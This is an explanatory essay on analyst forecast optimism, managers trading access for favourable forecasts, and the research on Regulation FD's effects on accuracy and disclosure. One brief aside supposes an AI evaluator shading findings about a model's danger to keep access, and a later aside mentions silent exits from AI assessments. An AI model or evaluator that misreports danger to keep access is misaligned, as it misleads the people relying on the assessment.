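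Before 2000, analysts' average overestimates of earnings could be large. In *Why so Much Error in Analysts' Earnings Forecasts?*, Chopra (1998) found that forecasts for the market as a whole started out 11.2% above actual earnings. Forecasts made close to the announcement were much more accurate. *Earnings Predictability And Broker-Analysts' Earnings Forecast Bias* (Eames and Glover, 2017) covers 73,815 company-quarters from 1984 to 1996. In that sample, late forecasts exceeded earnings by an average of 0.1% of the share price, or 5 cents on a $50 share. The median error was zero, so a minority of large overestimates produced the average.

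Forecasts can be too optimistic on average without any flattery. Suppose a company earns $1.00 per share nine times out of ten and 50 cents the tenth time, when it writes off a failed investment. An analyst who wants to minimize the average size of their errors will forecast $1.00 every time. Earnings average 95 cents, so the forecasts will be 5 cents too high on average. Average optimism is therefore weak evidence that analysts were trading favorable forecasts for access. Stronger evidence would be that analysts were more optimistic when access was more valuable, or that managers rewarded the favorable ones.

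### Why an honest forecaster might shade upward

*Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* (Lim 2001) showed that an analyst can become more accurate by pleasing managers. Lim models an analyst who wants the smallest possible forecasting error and cares about managers only as a source of information. If optimism earns managers' goodwill, and goodwill brings information, the most accurate forecast this analyst can make is an optimistic one.

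The average squared error of a forecast is the square of its bias plus its variance. Bias is how far the forecasts are off on average, and variance is how widely they scatter around that average. Call the bias *b*, in cents per share. Suppose an unbiased analyst, whom managers tell nothing, has a variance of 4, and each cent of optimism earns enough information to reduce the variance by 2. The total error is then

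*b*² + 4 − 2*b* = (*b* − 1)² + 3.

| Bias *b* | Error from bias, *b*² | Variance, 4 − 2*b* | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The analyst does best by publishing a number one cent too high, which reduces the total error from 4 to 3. A small bias helps because the error it adds is only the square of its size. A tenth of a cent of optimism adds 0.01 to the error, while the information the analyst gets in return removes 0.2. At two cents, the error added by the bias cancels the whole gain.

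More generally, if each cent of optimism reduces the variance by *k*, the best bias is *k*/2. When managers have no useful information to give, or must give it to everyone, *k* and the best bias are both zero. When public information is poor and a manager's hints help a lot, *k* is large. Lim's model therefore predicts that analysts will be more optimistic about companies whose earnings are hard to forecast, which researchers can test.

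Investors might even benefit. A reader who knows about the one-cent bias can subtract it, leaving an error of 2, half that of the honest analyst who gets no information from managers. A reader who doesn't know about the bias still gets a smaller error than the honest analyst's, but it is always in the same direction, so this reader will tend to pay slightly too much for stocks.

Once the manager has talked, the analyst would do best to break the bargain and publish an unbiased forecast. Presumably the analyst doesn't because the same manager could refuse to talk next quarter. The model therefore fits lasting relationships better than single encounters.

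Lim's analyst is neither lazy nor corrupt, and an AI evaluator who wanted only the best estimate of a model's danger could reason the same way. But squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. Someone assessing whether a model could help build a weapon should worry much more about understating the danger, so they would have less reason to shade their findings to keep access.

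### Whether optimism rose where access was worth more

Francis and Philbrick (1993) studied Value Line, a research firm with no brokerage or investment bank. A separate group there sets the stock ratings, so an analyst may have to cover a company that Value Line has just told investors to sell. They thought such an analyst might try to make up for the rating with a generous earnings forecast. According to Choi, they found that from 1987 to 1989 forecasts for stocks rated "sell" were too high by an average of 23 cents, or 12% of the forecast, compared with 19 cents, or 9%, for stocks rated "hold". The difference fits their hypothesis, but chance alone would produce one this large about 7% of the time.

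The motive is also open to dispute. In *Value line quarterly EPS forecast error*, Baird (2017) found a similar pattern in 56,327 Value Line forecasts from 1999 to 2016, mostly after Regulation FD. Forecasts for sell-rated stocks were 6.5 cents too high on average, while those for buy-rated stocks were 2.3 cents too low. Baird thinks the analysts wanted to look credible to investors. If a company rated "sell" beats its forecast, the rating looks wrong, so the analyst keeps the forecast high. On this account, managers would have preferred a low forecast that they could beat.

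Das, Levine and Sivaramakrishnan (1998) tested the prediction about hard-to-forecast companies, using Value Line's annual forecasts from 1989 to 1993. The forecasts were too high by an average of 1.5% of the share price, or 75 cents on a $50 share. They were more optimistic for companies with less predictable earnings, even after the researchers allowed for company size, the number of analysts following the company, and its rating.

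Lim found the same relationship in brokerage analysts' quarterly forecasts from 1984 to 1996. Eames and Glover reran Lim's test and confirmed it for those years, but the effect is small. By my calculation from their figures, a one-standard-deviation increase in unpredictability went with about half a cent more optimism on a $50 share. They found no relationship for 1997 to 2000. A 1995 law had made it legally safer for executives to publish their own forecasts, and many more companies began to do so. Eames and Glover argue that managers used this guidance to lower analysts' forecasts to a level they could beat. Regulation FD can't explain the change, since it wasn't yet in force.

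Eames and Glover also argue that Lim's result was misleading even for the period Lim studied. Analysts tend to be too optimistic about companies that turn out to earn little, and extreme earnings are hard to predict. When Eames and Glover compared companies with the same earnings, unpredictable ones got more pessimistic forecasts, even in Lim's period. But this comparison has a problem, because optimism is the forecast minus actual earnings, so holding actual earnings fixed also fixes part of what is being measured. When they held the forecast fixed instead, Lim's result still appeared for 1984 to 1996 but reversed in later years. I think analysts were slightly more optimistic about unpredictable companies until the mid-1990s, for reasons that remain uncertain.

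Mest and Plummer (2003), in *Analysts' Rationality and Forecast Bias*, compared analysts' sales and earnings forecasts. They reasoned that managers care less about sales forecasts, so an analyst gains less by inflating them. They found more optimism in the earnings forecasts, as Lim's model predicts.

### How managers treated favorable analysts

These studies look at what analysts might have given in return for access. *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (Chen and Matsumoto, 2006) looks at the access they received. Chen and Matsumoto couldn't listen to managers' calls, so they used forecast accuracy as a proxy for access. An analyst's forecasts should improve relative to those of other analysts if a manager starts telling the analyst more, and worsen if the manager stops returning calls.

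Chen and Matsumoto compared analysts' relative accuracy before and after about 20,000 recommendations issued from September 1993 to June 2002. Analysts who issued more favorable recommendations improved more than those who issued less favorable ones. The timing of forecasts was consistent with this result, as both groups changed how often they issued forecasts independently of other analysts.

The University of Washington, where both researchers worked, said managers could shut out a critical analyst by barring them from meetings, canceling appointments, or refusing to take their questions on a conference call. Matsumoto said that analysts who expected such treatment might "be less inclined to issue a negative report in the first place".

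This design is stronger than comparing optimistic analysts with pessimistic ones, because a habitually careful analyst is careful both before and after an upgrade. But an analyst might upgrade a stock because a relationship with its managers had already improved, in which case the information came before the praise. Analysts may also work harder on companies they have just recommended.

The difference between favorable and unfavorable analysts existed before Regulation FD but not after it. This supports the access explanation, since there is no obvious reason for analysts' enthusiasm for their own picks to stop mattering in October 2000. But Chen and Matsumoto had about seven years of data from before the rule and only 20 months after it. Weaker favoritism could have continued undetected in that short period, which also coincided with a market slump.

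### Forecasts that start high and end low

Whether managers want high or low forecasts depends on the timing. Executives can usually sell their own shares only after an earnings announcement. Before the announcement, they want a forecast low enough for the company to beat, because beating it lifts the share price. Afterward, they want high forecasts for the coming year, which keep the price up while they sell. An analyst who wanted to please them would therefore start the year with forecasts that are too high and end it with forecasts that are slightly too low.

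Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, looked for such analysts in forecasts from January 1983 to June 2000. Their annual sample covers 7,871 analysts and has 228,904 observations, each consisting of one analyst's forecasts for one company in one year. They sorted the observations into four patterns.

| First forecast of the year | Last forecast before the announcement | Share of sample | Accuracy of the last forecast |
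|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | At or below actual earnings | 26% | Highest |
| Too high | Too high | 34% | Lowest |
| At or below actual earnings | At or below actual earnings | 31% | In between |
| At or below actual earnings | Too high | 9% | In between |

Ke and Yu scored accuracy by ranking the analysts who covered the same company, with 100 for the best and 0 for the worst. Analysts whose forecasts started high and ended low scored about 6.5 points above the rest. For a company with 21 analysts, which is about the average in the sample, each place in the ranking is worth 5 points, so a gap of 6.5 points is a little more than one place. This gap was much larger than the benefit of having followed the company longer than other analysts.

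These analysts also kept their jobs more often. Ke and Yu counted analysts as fired if they moved from a large brokerage to a small one or disappeared from the database, which about 15% did in a typical year. Among equally accurate analysts, those who used the high-then-low pattern for an extra quarter of the companies they covered were about one percentage point less likely to be counted as fired. Ke and Yu acknowledge that the measure is crude, because some of those who disappeared may have left for better jobs.

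The result may partly reflect how Ke and Yu defined the pattern. An analyst who honestly starts too high, discovers through good research that profits will be weak, and cuts the forecast in time would be both accurate and in the friendly group without having flattered anyone. Ke and Yu offer two partial answers. First, analysts who showed the pattern were also more accurate the following year, although for quarterly forecasts this result was not statistically significant. Second, the benefit was larger at companies whose executives were selling a lot of stock, which is hard to explain by skill alone. But this second result disappeared when they measured the amount of selling instead of separating heavy sellers from the rest.

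Their findings don't fit the simplest version of Lim's account. Analysts whose forecasts were too high from start to finish were the least accurate, and analysts who were more optimistic than their peers were more likely to be fired. If managers rewarded bias, they rewarded the kind that was useful to them at the time. A researcher who looked only for optimism would miss half of this bias and mistake the final low forecast for a sign of independence. *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?*, by Barth, Landsman and colleagues, also connects low forecasts with strategy. Companies narrowly beat forecasts much more often than they narrowly miss them, and the paper attributes about 66% of this imbalance to analysts. An analyst with good news raises the target price but doesn't raise the earnings forecast enough, which leaves the company with a forecast that is easy to beat.

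The analysts who used the pattern most were more experienced, worked for larger brokerages, and were more likely to appear in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual list of stars. Ke and Yu suggest that managers saved their information for analysts whom investors listened to. They also point out that a manager who told every friendly analyst the same thing would give none of them an edge over the others.

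### Other reasons to be optimistic

The best-known alternative explanation is investment banking. A brokerage that wants to manage a company's next share sale has a reason to praise the company, whether or not its managers tell the analyst anything. Michaely and Womack (1999) studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Analysts at the lead underwriter, the bank that ran the offering, issued 50% more buy recommendations than other analysts. Over two years, stocks that only the underwriter's analysts recommended trailed the market benchmark by 18.1%, while those that only other analysts recommended beat it by 45.5%.

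This is much stronger evidence of bias than anything in the literature on access, and it fits the abuses that led to a 2003 settlement between regulators and ten large securities firms. But it mostly concerns recommendations. Lin and McNichols (1998) studied companies that sold additional shares between 1989 and 1994. Analysts at the underwriting banks gave more favorable recommendations than other analysts, but Baird notes that their earnings forecasts were generally no more optimistic. Perhaps the banks' analysts limited their flattery to recommendations because a buy recommendation, unlike an earnings forecast, has no set date on which everyone finds out whether it was right.

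Banking could also have biased forecasts downward. Karceski, Lakonishok and other researchers argue that in the 1990s boom, analysts adjusted their forecasts to help companies avoid disappointing investors, because they wanted to win those companies as banking clients. This would produce the same low final forecasts that Ke and Yu attribute to access.

Ke and Yu therefore compared analysts at major underwriters with analysts at brokerages that never earned investment banking revenue between 1980 and 2002. They found no sign that the benefits of the high-then-low pattern were larger at the underwriters. Investment banking can't be the whole explanation, though it may have contributed at the underwriters. Value Line's optimism is also hard to attribute to investment banking, since the firm had no investment banking business.

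Analysts had career reasons for optimism too. Hong and Kubik explain that brokers like optimistic forecasts because these forecasts attract new buyers, who pay commissions. A pessimistic forecast mostly interests people who already own the stock and the few investors willing to bet on a fall. An analyst might therefore be optimistic to please an employer, with no manager involved. A later study by Cowen, Groysberg and Healy supports this indirectly, since it found that analysts at brokerages with no underwriting business made more optimistic forecasts than those at firms with large underwriting and trading operations.

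Analysts' career and access motives for optimism are hard to separate, because information from managers made analysts more accurate, and accuracy protected their jobs. The commission motive, however, doesn't explain why a manager's share sales would affect an analyst's optimism, because commissions depend on pleasing buyers.

Published research could look biased even if every analyst were honest, because analysts could choose which companies to cover. Suppose five analysts expect a company to earn 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 cents, and it then earns 100. Their average forecast was exactly right. But if the two most pessimistic analysts had stopped covering the company to spend their time on stocks they liked, the other three would have averaged 110. Silent exits from AI assessments would distort the record in the same way, except that the company under review would be the one leaving.

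McNichols and O'Brien (1997) studied the recommendations of 523 analysts from July 1987 to December 1994 and found evidence that analysts chose to cover companies they really liked. The analysts rated newly added stocks higher than the ones they already followed, whereas a general bias should have made them about equally generous to both. But selection doesn't explain why they also took longer to downgrade a stock than to upgrade one, as if they were putting off bad news.

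Selection can't explain all the evidence on access. Value Line's rating system always places 400 of its roughly 1,700 stocks in the two lowest categories, so its analysts can't write only about companies they like. Chen and Matsumoto compared analysts who made forecasts both before and after a recommendation. But researchers can introduce selection themselves. Ke and Yu warn that many studies include only analysts with several years of data. If friendly analysts last longer, these studies omit some of the analysts who refused to offer optimism in return for access.

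### What researchers inferred without hearing the calls

None of these studies observed a manager giving an analyst private information in return for a favorable forecast. Green, Jame and colleagues (2015) note that research on management access has often used indirect measures, such as how close an analyst lives to a company or whether the analyst went to the same university as its executives, and they count Chen and Matsumoto's use of favorable opinions among these measures. News reports and anecdotes do describe companies cutting off critics, so the practice existed, but they don't establish how common it was.

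The access explanation claims that managers told favorable analysts more, and that analysts knew this and shaded their work to benefit from it. Chen and Matsumoto's results support the first claim fairly well but not the second, because they would look the same if every analyst had been sincere and managers had preferred talking to the ones who liked their company. Lim's pattern and Ke and Yu's bear more directly on the second claim, but Lim's is small and disputed, and Ke and Yu say that they "merely document associations".

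Nobody has shown how much of analysts' optimism came from wanting access. An analyst at a bank in 1998 might have wanted the company's underwriting business, phone calls with its managers and a bonus based on commissions, and one generous forecast would have helped with all three. Regulation FD offered a way to separate these motives because it restricted managers' private disclosures more than two years before the settlement changed how banks treated their analysts.

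## Regulation FD: effects on accuracy and the amount of information

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") in August 2000, and the rule took effect on October 23. A manager who wanted to warn a favored analyst about weak profits now had to warn everyone else at the same time. A company could comply by publishing what it used to say in private or by not saying it at all, so investors as a whole could have ended up knowing more or less than before.

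### What the rule requires

Regulation FD applies to companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file reports with it, but not to foreign governments or most foreign companies. Under *Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, the rule covers only statements by senior officials and by other staff or agents who regularly talk to market professionals or shareholders. A company isn't responsible under the rule for an employee who leaks information in breach of a duty to the company.

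eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure* covers disclosures to brokers, investment advisers, large institutional investors, investment funds, and people associated with any of these. Sell-side analysts are covered because they work for brokers. It also covers disclosures to shareholders who could reasonably be expected to trade on the information. Companies can still talk privately to journalists, customers, suppliers and regulators.

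The rule restricts only material nonpublic information. Information is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable shareholder who is deciding whether to invest. The SEC refused to replace this test with a fixed list in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release that adopted the rule, but it named earnings, mergers and new products as subjects that need care. It was strictest about earnings guidance. An official who privately tells an analyst that earnings will be higher than, lower than, or even the same as forecast has probably broken the rule. However, an official may give an analyst an immaterial detail, even if it completes a "mosaic" of details that leads the analyst to an important conclusion.

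The deadline for publishing depends on whether the disclosure was intentional, meaning that the speaker knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was both material and nonpublic. If it was intentional, the company must publish the information simultaneously. If it was accidental, then once a senior official learns of the mistake and its importance, the company has 24 hours or until the New York Stock Exchange next opens, whichever is later. If the official finds out on a Friday evening, the deadline is Monday's opening. The company can publish through an SEC filing, a press release, or a conference call that it has announced and opened to the public.

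Regulation FD exempts some private disclosures. Companies can share material information with lawyers, bankers and accountants who owe them a duty of trust, and can disclose it in connection with most registered share offerings. The original rule also exempted credit rating agencies that published their ratings. The broadest exemption covers anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. SEC staff confirmed in August 2009, in answers reproduced in PwC's *Section 101. Rule 100* (2009), that this includes analysts who agree to keep the information confidential until it is public. They don't have to promise not to trade on it, although trading could still break insider trading laws. This exemption doesn't help much with an analyst's main job, because publishing a forecast based on confidential information could reveal it.

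### The SEC's reasons and the industry's warning

The SEC's main reason for adopting Regulation FD was fairness. Companies were giving some analysts and institutions early warnings of their results, and those who heard first could make money at the expense of those who didn't. The SEC thought this damaged confidence in the markets much as insider trading does. It also argued that companies no longer needed analysts to spread news, because they could reach investors directly over the internet.

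The SEC also worried that managers were using information to win favor. It wrote that analysts "may feel pressured to report favorably about a company" to keep their access, and cited reports that companies had excluded critical analysts from calls and meetings. The agency admitted that it couldn't measure how common selective disclosure was, since companies don't do it openly. It relied instead on press reports, surveys of company staff, and its own staff's experience.

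Nearly 6,000 people and organizations commented on the proposal. Most were individual investors, and almost all of them supported it. Many in the securities industry warned of a chilling effect, in which companies would disclose less overall because the rule would make disclosure riskier. They argued that company officials would stop having informal conversations because they couldn't judge on the spot whether a fact was material. The Securities Industry Association added that analysts would compete less vigorously for information.

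The SEC responded by reducing the legal risk. Investors can't sue a company merely for violating Regulation FD, and the SEC has to show that an official acted knowingly or recklessly. The agency also dropped its original plan to cover disclosures to anyone outside the company. These changes addressed the fear of lawsuits, but reducing legal risk couldn't remove another reason a manager might keep quiet, which is that competitors would read a public announcement.

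Analysts soon reported that they were getting less information. *Who is Afraid of Reg FD* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2002) cites a 2001 industry survey in which about 90% of sell-side analysts said they had regularly interviewed top managers before the rule. About 70% said this contact had since declined, and 80% said companies were giving less earnings guidance. But analysts had lobbied against the rule and had just lost a privilege, so their complaints are weak evidence about what the public lost. Corporate investor relations staff said they were providing as much information as before.

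### Whether forecasts became less accurate

If managers had been telling analysts the truth in private, forecasts should have become less accurate once the managers stopped. Agrawal, Chadha and Chen (2006), in *Who Is Afraid of Reg FD*, found that both individual and consensus forecasts became less accurate after the rule, mostly for smaller companies and for forecasts made early. Analysts also disagreed more, and their disagreement grew over time. The study covered forecasts from March 1995 to June 2004, according to LeCompte, in *Regulation FD is Working*.

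The 2002 draft by Agrawal and Chadha gives more detail but covers only the first three quarters under the rule. They divided the size of each forecast error by the share price, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low. They compared each analyst's errors on the same company before and after the rule, so changes in which analysts covered which companies couldn't produce the result. In one of their main estimates, errors grew by 0.6% of the share price, or 30 cents on a $50 share. The increase was much larger for companies worth $200 million or less.

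Thirty cents is a surprisingly large increase. In an early article on their own research, Mohanram and Sunder found that the average error rose only from 4.9 cents to 6.2 cents a share. Part of the difference comes from dividing each error by the share price, which means low-priced shares can dominate the average. A 5-cent error on a $2 share is 2.5% of the price, equivalent to $1.25 on a $50 share.

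Dividing by price also makes errors seem to grow when the market falls. A 5-cent error is 0.1% of a $50 share but 0.2% of the same share at $25, even though the analyst has done no worse. In Mohanram and Sunder's data, errors rose by about 27% in cents but by 77% relative to price. Agrawal and Chadha divided by forecast sales per share instead and got similar results, so falling prices probably don't explain their whole finding.

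Mohanram and Sunder compared forecasts from November 2000 to June 2001 with forecasts for the same companies a year earlier. This removes seasonal differences, but the earlier months were mostly at the height of the internet boom and the later ones after the crash. When they controlled for unexpectedly poor earnings, the rule no longer had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. This is weaker evidence that the rule didn't reduce accuracy if "unexpectedly poor" means below analysts' expectations rather than below last year's earnings. Earnings might have fallen short of expectations because managers stopped warning analysts, whereas a fall from last year's earnings has little to do with what managers tell them.

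Agrawal and Chadha also tried to rule out the recession as the cause. It officially began in March 2001, but errors had already grown for the quarter ending in December 2000. In that quarter, consumer services was the only industry whose profits had fallen by at least 10% from a year earlier, yet forecasts also got worse in finance, technology, basic industries and consumer non-durables. This persuades me that the recession wasn't the only cause, but it doesn't rule out the broader slowdown. If analysts expected a technology company's profits to grow 20% and they grew only 5%, the forecast would be badly wrong even though the company wouldn't count as being in a downturn.

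### More digging, and why disagreement can be useful

Analysts can change how they work without changing their average error. To study such changes, Mohanram and Sunder used a model that estimates how much analysts rely on shared information, such as company announcements, and how much they rely on information they find themselves. Analysts who rely on shared information tend to make the same mistakes as each other, unlike those who do their own research.

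Let *C* be the part of the average squared error that analysts have in common, and *D* the part that differs between them. The model measures the precision of information, which is higher when errors are smaller:

- shared information: *C* / (*C* + *D*)²
- individual information: *D* / (*C* + *D*)²
- total information: 1 / (*C* + *D*)

Suppose *C* falls from 3 to 2 after the rule and *D* rises from 1 to 2. A typical analyst's squared error is still 4, but more of the analyst's information now comes from individual research.

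| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
| Individual information | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Total information | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Squared error of the average of ten forecasts, *C* + *D*/10 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The early article reported the same pattern as this invented example. Shared information became less precise, individual information became more precise, and the total barely changed. Greater dispersion can therefore be a sign that analysts are doing more of their own research, even though it looks like a loss of quality. Investors who average the forecasts would benefit, because averaging partly cancels out individual mistakes but not shared ones.

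This favorable reading conflicts with Agrawal and colleagues' finding that the consensus got worse too. If analysts had fully replaced what managers used to tell them with their own research, the consensus should have improved. The two teams therefore disagree about how well analysts made up for the lost information and about how to adjust for the crash.

The published version, *How Has Regulation FD Affected the Operations of Financial Analysts* (Mohanram and Sunder, 2006), again found that analysts put more effort into their own research, partly by dropping companies that many others followed and taking on less popular ones. Kellogg Insight's *Savvy Financial Analysts Adapt to Regulation ‘Fair Disclosure’* (2007) reports that in this version, whose sample ran to December 2001, accuracy did not worsen overall and the quality of shared information was unchanged, whereas the early article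 reported it as lower. Analysts at big brokerages each covered about one fewer company, which is consistent with each company taking more work.

Sunder gave Kellogg Insight the example of an imaginary retailer called Big Mart. Before Regulation FD, an analyst might have learned its expected sales from a contact at the company. Now the company would have to tell everyone, including its competitors, so it might not share the figure at all. The analyst could instead visit stores, count customers, estimate how much they were buying, and combine this with figures on national spending. This work is independent, but it takes much longer than a phone call, and some of the effort goes into rediscovering what the company already knows.

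### Well-connected analysts lost their advantage

If private information had helped some analysts more than others, analysts' forecasts should have become more alike after the rule. In their early article, Mohanram and Sunder sorted analysts into four groups by their accuracy from 1997 to November 1999. They compared the groups' errors over the following months and again after the rule.

| Accuracy in 1997–1999 | Average error before the rule, on a $50 share | Average error after the rule, on a $50 share |
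|---|---|---|
| Best quarter | 9.5 cents | 19 cents |
| Second quarter | 11 cents | 19 cents |
| Third quarter | 12.5 cents | 19 cents |
| Worst quarter | 15 cents | 21 cents |

The analysts whose past forecasts had been most accurate stayed ahead of the least accurate until Regulation FD took effect, after which the two groups did not differ significantly. If the best group had only been lucky, the gap would have closed earlier, as soon as the period used to sort the analysts ended. The most accurate analysts had also been more likely to work for big brokerages or for the bank that took the company public, which suggests that connections had helped them. But the crash might have contributed too, if it made earnings so hard to predict that skill made little difference.

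Findlay and Mathew (2006), in *An Examination of the Differential Impact of Regulation FD on Analysts' Forecast*, reached a similar conclusion using a database of 3,000 analysts (the figure is from CXO Advisory's *Regulation FD*). Before the rule, working for a large brokerage and having long experience with a company both helped explain which analysts were most accurate, but afterward neither did. Findlay and Mathew treat both as signs of access to private information. This is more convincing for brokerage size than for experience, since someone who has studied a company for years should know it better even without private information from its managers.

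Findlay and Mathew also found that accuracy fell overall, while previously weak analysts improved and strong ones got worse. If analysts had merely lost private information, only those who had received it should have become less accurate. The weaker analysts may have improved because companies published more, or because they worked harder once they had a fair chance of winning.

Kellogg Insight reports that analysts at big brokerages whom *Institutional Investor* had ranked as stars in 1999 still made better forecasts after the rule. The early article concluded the opposite, so the evidence isn't settled. If the later result is right, these analysts had good research skills as well as good connections.

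### What small companies lost

Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2004), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, used quarterly data from 1997 to 2002 to compare each company with itself before and after the rule, controlling for changes in its size and performance. They classed the bottom half of companies by size as small and the top fifth as big.

| | Small companies | Big companies |
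|---|---|---|
| Analyst forecasts per quarter | Down 17% | Up 7% |
| Companies' own early earnings announcements | No significant increase | Almost twice as likely |
| Forecast errors and price swings at earnings announcements | Up | No significant increase |
| Cost of capital | Up | No significant change |

Medium-sized companies lost about 5% of their forecasts. The cost of capital is the return investors demand for their money, and they tend to demand more when they know less about a company. A small company with a higher cost of capital may have to sell more of its shares to raise the same amount, or cancel a project.

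Large companies seem to have replaced private hints with public announcements. Small companies could have done the same, but public announcements only help if someone pays attention to them. Before the rule, a small company could attract an analyst by offering exclusive information. Without that incentive, the analyst might earn more by covering a large company whose shares many clients trade.

Among small companies, the cost of capital rose significantly for those that lost all their analysts but not for those that had never had any. This comparison is the most telling because a general fear of small stocks after the crash should have affected both groups. But analysts may have abandoned companies that were already getting into trouble, and that trouble would then explain part of the rise. Economists still disagree about this result, and some find no rise in the cost of capital even for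 small companies.

Gomes and colleagues found that companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, lost more analysts than others of similar size, and their cost of capital rose more. Conversation may be especially valuable for these companies because an analyst can ask a biotechnology executive follow-up questions about research that a press release leaves unclear. The study found no chilling effect at companies with a high risk of shareholder lawsuits, although the industry had predicted that fear of liability would silence managers. The losses seem to have come instead from complex information and lost coverage. The SEC's late changes to the rule may have reduced the fear of liability.

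This appears to contradict Mohanram and Sunder's finding that analysts moved toward companies that few others followed. The samples may explain the difference. Mohanram and Sunder included only companies with at least four forecasts both before and after the rule, which probably excluded many of the smallest companies and any that lost all coverage. Analysts could have moved from very widely followed companies to moderately followed ones while dropping the smallest.

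### Separating the rule from the crash

Every large American company came under Regulation FD on the same day, so researchers had no obvious group of similar American companies to compare them with. The internet bubble had burst earlier in 2000, and a recession followed. In early 2001, US exchanges finished switching share prices from fractions of a dollar to cents. This narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, which some researchers used to judge whether certain traders knew more than others. Corporate accounting reforms followed in 2002, and the settlement over analysts' banking conflicts in 2003.

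The crash dominates the data if a study covers only a short period after Regulation FD, but a longer period includes the later reforms. Gomes and colleagues ended their sample in the third quarter of 2002 to avoid the growing scrutiny of analysts. Agrawal and colleagues continued to 2004, which let them see whether the effects lasted, but the later reforms might have caused some of the changes they found.

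These choices help explain why the early studies' results differed so much. Gomes and colleagues found general agreement that companies made more voluntary public disclosures after the rule, but conflicting results on nearly everything else, including accuracy, dispersion, trading costs, and how much prices jumped when earnings came out.

Francis, Nanda and Wang (2006), in *Re-examining the effects of regulation fair disclosure using foreign listed firms*, used a comparison group of foreign companies that were exempt from Regulation FD. These companies trade in the United States through American depositary receipts, certificates that represent their shares, so they were exposed to the same crash and the same change in pricing as US companies.

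Suppose the average forecast error rises from 5 cents to 7 at American companies and from 6 to 8 at exempt foreign companies. Because errors rose by 2 cents in both groups, something other than the rule was probably responsible, but a researcher who looked only at the American companies would attribute the increase to the rule. If errors at the foreign companies had risen by only half a cent, the estimate of the rule's effect would be the remaining 1.5 cents.

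With this method, Francis and colleagues found that the rule had no distinct effect on forecast accuracy, forecast dispersion, price volatility, trading volume, or how efficiently prices reflected information. This seriously weakens the claim that Regulation FD made the average forecast worse. But some foreign companies may have followed the rule voluntarily to reassure American investors, which would hide part of its effect. Foreign companies that list in the United States also tend to be large, so they are a poor comparison for the small American companies where other researchers found the most harm.

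The one difference Francis and colleagues found was that analysts' reports became less informative for American companies than for exempt ones, as would be expected if managers were telling analysts less in private. *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (Gintschel and Markov, 2002) had already found that forecasts and recommendations moved share prices 32% less in the year after the rule than in the year before. The comparison with exempt companies makes it harder to attribute that fall to the crash.

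The change may have been small for the largest companies. *Effect of Reg FD on Information in Analysts' Rating Changes*, which covers a random sample of S&P 500 stocks, found that investors responded to analysts' rating changes in the same way as before. It is also unclear whether a weaker response to analysts is bad for investors. The market has lost information if a report moves the price less because neither the analyst nor anyone else knows the news, but not if the company has already published it.

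### The 2013 review and later evidence

*Regulation FD* (Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson, 2013) reviewed more than a decade of this research and concluded that the rule had removed the information advantage of certain analysts and investors. Some companies had expanded their public disclosures, and investors in the average company did not seem worse informed. But the review found a chilling effect for small or high-technology companies, where the total amount of information in the market fell.

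I think this is the best summary of the evidence because it explains how the SEC and its critics could both be partly right. A large retailer can put its sales forecast in a press release and expect dozens of analysts to read it, while a small software company may have no analysts left to read its announcement and may be hurt the most if a competitor reads it. An average over all companies can hide this loss.

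Some later research is less favorable. Jiang and Nanda (2017), in *Does "Level Playing Field" Improve Real Efficiency*, found that the rule made share prices less informative and lowered companies' value, especially for companies that had relied more on selective disclosure. Companies' investment also became less responsive to their share prices. Managers can learn what outsiders think of their plans from the share price, so a less informative price may lead them to make worse decisions.

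*Did Analyst Forecast Accuracy and Dispersion Improve after 2002*, which covers forecasts from October 1993 to September 2013, found that forecasts became more accurate and less dispersed shortly after the reforms of the early 2000s, but later became significantly less accurate and more dispersed. It attributes the later decline largely to the quality of companies' financial reports. So much else changed over those twenty years that the trend is weak evidence of Regulation FD's effect on accuracy.

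More recent research has looked for signs of private information in share prices. *Is news really news* (Kitchens, Parham and Yung, 2024) addresses the economist Richard Roll's 1988 finding that a company's share price moved about as much on days without public news as on days with it, although prices should move more when there is news. Kitchens and colleagues argue that privileged investors were trading on the news before it became public. After the United States and the European Union restricted selective disclosure, more of the movement occurred on days with public news. Because the pattern also appears under European rules, the American crash is a less likely explanation for it.

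This is good evidence that the rules changed *when* information reached the market, which was much of what the SEC wanted. It can't show whether companies stopped releasing some information altogether, because it covers only the timing of news that they did release.

Ali, Durney and colleagues (2025) found in *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* that analysts' reports became more informative after the SEC lost its first court case over the rule, in 2005. Francis and colleagues had found the reverse when the rule came in. The crash was long over by 2005, so this is further evidence that the rule had been keeping useful information out of analysts' reports. It also means that managers still had information to give analysts that investors wanted, five years after the ban.

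## Favoritism and optimism after Regulation FD

Regulation FD restricted what managers could tell analysts in private, but managers could still choose which analysts to talk to. *Sell-Side School Ties* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2010) provides the clearest evidence that the rule took away something valuable. It examined stock recommendations by analysts with university ties to a company's senior officers. Before the rule, these recommendations earned 9.36% a year more than the same analysts' other recommendations. Afterward, the advantage was nearly zero.

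In Britain, which didn't change its disclosure rules, the advantage remained large throughout the period. The internet crash hit British shares too, so it can't easily explain why only American analysts lost the advantage. But analysts form their school ties long before they rate a company, so they can't earn those ties by praising it. The study therefore shows that well-connected analysts lost an advantage, but it doesn't show that managers stopped rewarding favorable analysts.

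### What managers can still tell one analyst

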